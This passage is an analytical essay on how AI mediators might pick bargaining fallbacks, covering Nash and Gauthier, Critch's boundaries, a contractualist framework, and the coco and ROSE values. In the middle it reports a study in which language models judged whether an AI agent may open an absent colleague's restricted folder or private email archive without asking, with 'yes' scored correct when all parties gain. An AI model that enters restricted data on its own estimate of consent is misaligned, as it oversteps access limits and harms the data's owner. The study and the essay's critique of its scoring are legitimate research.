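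The list of options also matters. A system that only compares building the channel with not building it can't recommend that A return the upper field as part of the deal. Levine and colleagues reduce this risk by asking for solutions that the case description doesn't mention.

The system also needs a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail, at least if it measures gains as bargaining theory does. Even without one, it may treat some existing claims as fixed. If A's title to the field is one of them, B can bargain over the water but not the land.

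### When nobody states the fallback

Levine and colleagues define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents freely join because each expects to do better than with his best outside option. The agreement must also be free from deception, manipulation and coercion. This rules out a contract that B signs at swordpoint, but it may not rule out one that B signs because raids have left him with 2 units, since the condition applies to the agreement itself and A's best outside option may still be to raid.

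Levine and colleagues measure the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying everyone's gains, as Nash did. Each gain is relative to "a non-cooperative baseline", which they leave undefined. If this means what A and B would get by acting without any agreement, it is the natural distribution, which leads to 15 and 7 when the total is 22. If it means what each would get by working alone in peace, it is the direct-production position, which leads to 10 and 12. The first reading fits the wording better. Gauthier rejected that starting point, although Levine and colleagues cite his *Morals by Agreement* among the works that inspired them.

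Finding the best arrangement can take more time and computing power than a system has. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that the system choose among less demanding methods by weighing the expected benefit of each against the resources it requires. These methods range from having the affected people actually negotiate, through simulating their negotiation (virtual bargaining), to applying a ready-made rule, such as a ban on touching other people's property.

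They tested rules and virtual bargaining on four language models released in 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts using 130 stories in which a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property while the neighbour is on holiday and can't be reached. In one hard case, Hank would get $1 million for replacing a single flower with a plastic one, and in one easy case, ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains. Another 240 stories, half of them hard, put an AI agent in a similar position. In one, the agent could help to win a $1 million grant by opening a file in an absent colleague's restricted folder.

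The researchers counted "no" as the right answer in every easy case. In every hard case they counted "yes", because everyone stood to gain if Hank or the agent broke the rule. They compared four prompts, instructing the models to answer without explanation, apply the most obvious rules, simulate a negotiation, or first choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the situation was and how much was at stake.

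In the stories about AI agents, the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, following rules used little text but gave low accuracy. Simulated negotiation was nearly perfect on both kinds of case but used the most text. Letting the model choose its method fell between the two, and helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers defined the right answer by mutual benefit and told the models to maximise mutual benefit, so the score largely measures whether a model can follow that instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also helped to write the stories about AI agents. Every story calls for a yes or a no, so no model has to say how much of the $1 million Hank's neighbour should get, and that is where the choice of baseline would matter.

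None of the prompts states what happens if the imagined talks fail. In the Hank stories, the researchers settle this in the plot. If Hank refuses, the stranger leaves and "everything remains as before", so the status quo is the fallback.

In other stories the model has to work out the fallback. In one, an AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is away. Without it, a launch will slip and the team may lose a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of secure work. When DeepSeek R1 simulated the negotiation, it listed waiting for Chloe's return as one option, noted what she would lose from the delay, and concluded that she would consent. It compared opening the archive with what would happen if everyone kept to the existing rules. That comparison is harmless here because nobody disputes that the archive is Chloe's.

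A model with no stated fallback would usually take the status quo, though this is an inference and not a finding of these tests. A description of a dispute normally includes who has what now, and in ordinary speech "no deal" means things stay as they are. To work out what A and B would have had without raids, a model needs a history that the prompt may not contain. A model that learned of the raids might still side with B, because it has picked up moral views in training. But Levine and colleagues' bargaining prompt includes an instruction to ignore prior assumptions about rights, which could weaken B's complaint that A took the field from him. It could also weaken A's claim to own the field, but A would still possess it.

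Methods that need little computation give existing rights a further advantage. A model that chooses its own method is supposed to apply a rule when the case is ordinary or the stakes are low. If B asks to draw a little water from a stream on A's land, the model applies the rule about other people's property without examining how the land became A's. Levine and colleagues want systems to revise such rules by returning to a simulated bargain when circumstances change, but this won't help B if the new bargain also starts from A's title.

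### A protected place to walk away to

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) starts from Nash's observation that what people get after talks fail can depend on what they do during the talks. If A can burn B's store because B turned him down, B's 2 units were never a secure fallback. A fallback, or disagreement point, stays constant only if something protects it. Critch says that for many people, their home is that protected fallback.

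He proposes to find disagreement points by looking for the boundaries of living systems. A boundary in his sense is a layer that separates such a system from its surroundings, and it doesn't depend entirely on the system's own opinion of where it lies. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network firewall, the separation between two social groups and a national border. To find out which protections exist before the talks begin, he would ask three questions in order:

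1. Does a physically strong boundary already separate the parties? If so, each can withdraw behind it and use what is inside.
2. If not, does a social convention protect the boundary?
3. If not, would the parties have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to respect each other's boundaries?

If a boundary protects B's store, A can't threaten to burn it, so he loses the 15.5 units the threat would have brought him. A can't fall back on raiding either, so each party is left with what he can produce inside his own fence, which gives 8 and 10.

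But suppose that last year A moved his fence to enclose B's best field, which yields 3 units a year. Before that, A would have produced 5 units and B 13. If they divide a total of 22 units starting from the new fence line, A gets 10 and B gets 12. If they start from the old one, A gets 7 and B gets 15. The theory of boundaries protects both parties from invasion during the talks, but A keeps the full 3 units he gained by invading beforehand.

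The order of the questions favours A. If his wall is strong, the first question already gives him a protected fallback, and the third never comes up. But only the third would let B argue that people who didn't know their own strength would have forbidden anyone to move a fence. Critch offers these as research ideas, and he wants to make the disagreement point definite, not to judge holdings. He notes that wars involve breaking old boundaries and drawing new ones, but he gives no test for when a new boundary deserves protection.

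Commenters on Critch's post raised this problem. One asked how the theory would identify boundaries that people should disregard, such as most software patents and national borders that don't match where people with different political preferences live. Another agreed and added that people often announce "a boundary" to manipulate others.

A third commenter doubted that any fallback for an AI could be acceptable to everyone. He imagined Steve, who believes that heretics must suffer, and Bob, whom Steve considers a heretic. Steve will reject any baseline on which the AI leaves Bob alone, and Bob will reject any on which it doesn't. A veil of ignorance doesn't help if Steve keeps his belief behind it. The commenter proposed giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences about that person, and accepting that Steve will object. This protects Bob's person much as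 Gauthier's right to one's own powers does, but it doesn't settle who owns the field.

### Ownership as an undisputed fact

A system can also do without a disagreement point. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) builds on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The system therefore compares the strength of each person's objections instead of their gains over a fallback. Several weak objections don't add up to a strong one, and A's ability to burn B's store gives A's objections no extra weight.

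Their example is a household assistant that knows one partner has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell the other. Telling would violate the smoker's privacy, which the smoker gives a weight of 3. It would also let the other partner make better-informed choices, and he gives this autonomy a weight of 2. Both weights meet the researchers' threshold of 2 for considering a reason. Privacy has the greater weight, so the assistant keeps the secret.

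The method divides information into axioms, which nobody may dispute, and ordinary premises, which people may challenge. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend putting the moral reasons among the premises and everything else among the axioms. In the example, it is an axiom that the smoker owns the information and hasn't agreed to share it. Under their rules, only the owner can raise a privacy objection, so this axiom determines who can object.

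Few people would object to that in the case of the cigarette. But suppose A wants an AI system to keep B out of a field that A enclosed last year, and the designer enters A's ownership as an axiom. If B gives a weight of 3 to feeding his family and A gives a weight of 2 to controlling the field, B may still win access, so the method doesn't always favour the present holder. But B can't argue that the field is his. If the weights were reversed, B would lose, no matter how recently A had taken the field.

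The recommendation about axioms isn't a strict requirement, so a designer could make ownership an ordinary premise and let B challenge it. The system would then need rules for when a challenge succeeds, and those rules would amount to a theory of how people acquire property. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also acknowledge that their method evaluates one action at a time, although the moral weight of a decision can depend on earlier ones. A's seizure of the field is one such earlier decision.

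They also point out that people who set their own weights could exaggerate them to win when bargaining. They expect that in practice designers will set the weights or the system will infer them from the context. This would stop A from inflating his claim, but B would depend on the designer's view of how much a meal matters compared with a fence.

### Rules that make threats less profitable

A designer who keeps the bargaining framework might try to remove the effects of force by choosing a different bargaining rule. One of several discussed on the forum LessWrong is the coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), which Kalai and Kalai developed. For A and B, it gives the same division as Nash's variable threats. The post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that the coco value comes from a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the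 other's. It therefore rewards threats, so the post looks for an alternative.

One such alternative is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". A writer using the name Diffractor introduced it in September 2022, according to LessWrong's topic page on *values handshakes*. The ROSE value is the average of the results when each party goes first. The party that goes first gets the most it can secure through its own moves when the other simply does what is best for itself, and the other party gets the rest of the largest possible total.

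To compare the two rules, suppose that only A has a move to make and B can only pay him. The outcomes before any payment are:

| A's move | A gets | B gets | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 | 14 | −6 |
| Raid | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Burn B's store | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Under the coco value, A's best lead over B comes from burning the store, so he again gets 15.5 and B gets 6.5. Under the ROSE value, A gets the 10 units that his most profitable move would bring him. B pays him 2 units to cooperate and keeps 12. If A loses the ability to burn the store, his coco value falls to 15, but his ROSE value stays at 10 because it depends on what he can take, not on the harm he can do. A raider who could take 13 units would get 13 under the ROSE value.

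This result depends on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the list includes every possible division of the 22 units, and A raids if the two can't agree. If A goes first, he can demand everything except the 2 units B would have after a raid, which gives him 20. If B goes first, he can demand everything except the 10 units A would have after a raid, which gives him 12. The average is 15 for A and 7 for B, the same as starting from the natural distribution and splitting the gains equally.

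Some threats also still work, because the ROSE value disregards damage that A could do whatever B did, but not damage that depends on B's answer. If A can arrange for the burning to happen only if B refuses, the same calculation gives him 15.5 and B 6.5.

Neither the ROSE value nor an equal split from present holdings corrects for past coercion. In the valley example, the settlers' descendants have 80 units, the hill people have 20, and an irrigation scheme would raise the total to 120. Under the ROSE value, the descendants get 100 if they go first and 80 if they go second, an average of 90, and the hill people get 30. An equal split of the gain produces the same division, because both rules take the parties' present options as input. A designer who wants to remove the effects of the conquest has to change that input.

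### An AI mediator between A and B

In the earlier example, A and B hold 15 and 7 units, and with the channel they could have 26 in total. The table shows what an AI mediator would recommend under different fallbacks if it split the surplus over each fallback equally.

| Fallback that the mediator uses | A and B at the fallback | Recommended division | Change from 15 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damage each threatens to do | 9 and 0 | 17.5 and 8.5 | +2.5 and +1.5 |
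| Anarchy, with A still the stronger | 10 and 2 | 17 and 9 | +2 and +2 |
| Anarchy, with the two now equally strong | 6 and 6 | 13 and 13 | −2 and +6 |
| Present legal holdings | 15 and 7 | 17 and 9 | +2 and +2 |
| Production without predation | 8 and 10 | 12 and 14 | −3 and +7 |

A mediator with the same bargaining rule and facts about the channel can therefore give A anything from 12 to 17.5 units. If it has to offer both parties more than they have today, it can't recommend 13 and 13 or 12 and 14.

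In the table, the fallback is a fact for the mediator to discover. This makes sense if the mediator only advises, but an AI system that also enforces the law helps determine the fallback. If it will collect everything B owes under the old contract, a failure to agree leaves the parties with 15 and 7. If it will stop raids but won't collect those payments, and trade between them ends too, they have 8 and 10. If it will do nothing, they are back in anarchy. The designer of such a system can't justify starting from 15 and 7 by saying that this is what would happen without a deal. It would happen because the designer had decided which claims the system would enforce.

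Levine and colleagues' tests don't show which of these fallbacks a language model would use, because they didn't vary how people had acquired their property or ask the models to divide a surplus. An experimenter could test this more directly by giving a model the present holdings of 15 and 7 with two different histories, one in which A earned his larger share and one in which he got it by raiding B, and asking for an exact division of the 26 units each time. If the model proposed about 17 and 9 in both cases, it would be starting from the status quo. If it moved towards 12 and 14 only after hearing about the raids, it would be correcting for coercion. The experimenter could also keep the history the same and change what each party would have if the talks failed, to see whether the model gives more to whoever has the better fallback.

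### The case for each default

The strongest practical reason to make the status quo the default is that people can predict what the system will do. A and B can look up who holds which title, and neither has to guess how a machine will judge events from ten years ago. A commenter on Critch's post quoted the economist David Friedman, who describes the laws and customs of civil society as a network of Schelling's conspicuous solutions. Friedman would refuse to pay a neighbour a small tribute even if paying cost less than defending himself in court. A system that often changed property rights would make it harder for people to know when to refuse such demands.

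Consent also favours the status quo, since A would refuse a division of 12 and 14. If the system imposes that division on him, Buchanan's question about who authorised the change applies to the system and its designer. The question matters more for an AI than for a single judge, since thousands of copies may rely on the same mistaken account of the past. People would also have a reason to lie about the past. B could claim that A had raided him for years, and a system that couldn't check might believe him.

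Fairness is the obvious reason to prefer a non-coercive default. If A and B consult the mediator about every new project, and it always splits the gains equally starting from what each holds now, B will never catch up with A, even though B did better than A when each lived from his own work.

If people expect AI mediators to start from existing holdings, they also have a reason to take what they can from others before the talks. A cut-off date in the past would remove this incentive without requiring the mediators to investigate older wrongs.

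If the designer took a non-coercive default from Gauthier, it would still need some other source of protection for people like C, because Gauthier's proviso covers only those with whom others expect to gain by cooperating. The default would also have to work when evidence is missing. A mediator that can't establish whether A moved the fence could calculate the division for each fence line and tell the parties how much the results differ. In the example with a total of 22 units, the difference is 3 units a year, which may be enough to justify an inquiry.

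The choice is easier for a system that only gives advice. It can show A and B the division that starts from present holdings next to the one that starts from production without predation, and explain what each assumes. A system that guards the field has to let B in or keep him out. It could keep him out for now and refer his claim to a court, as long as its designer hasn't made A's ownership an axiom.
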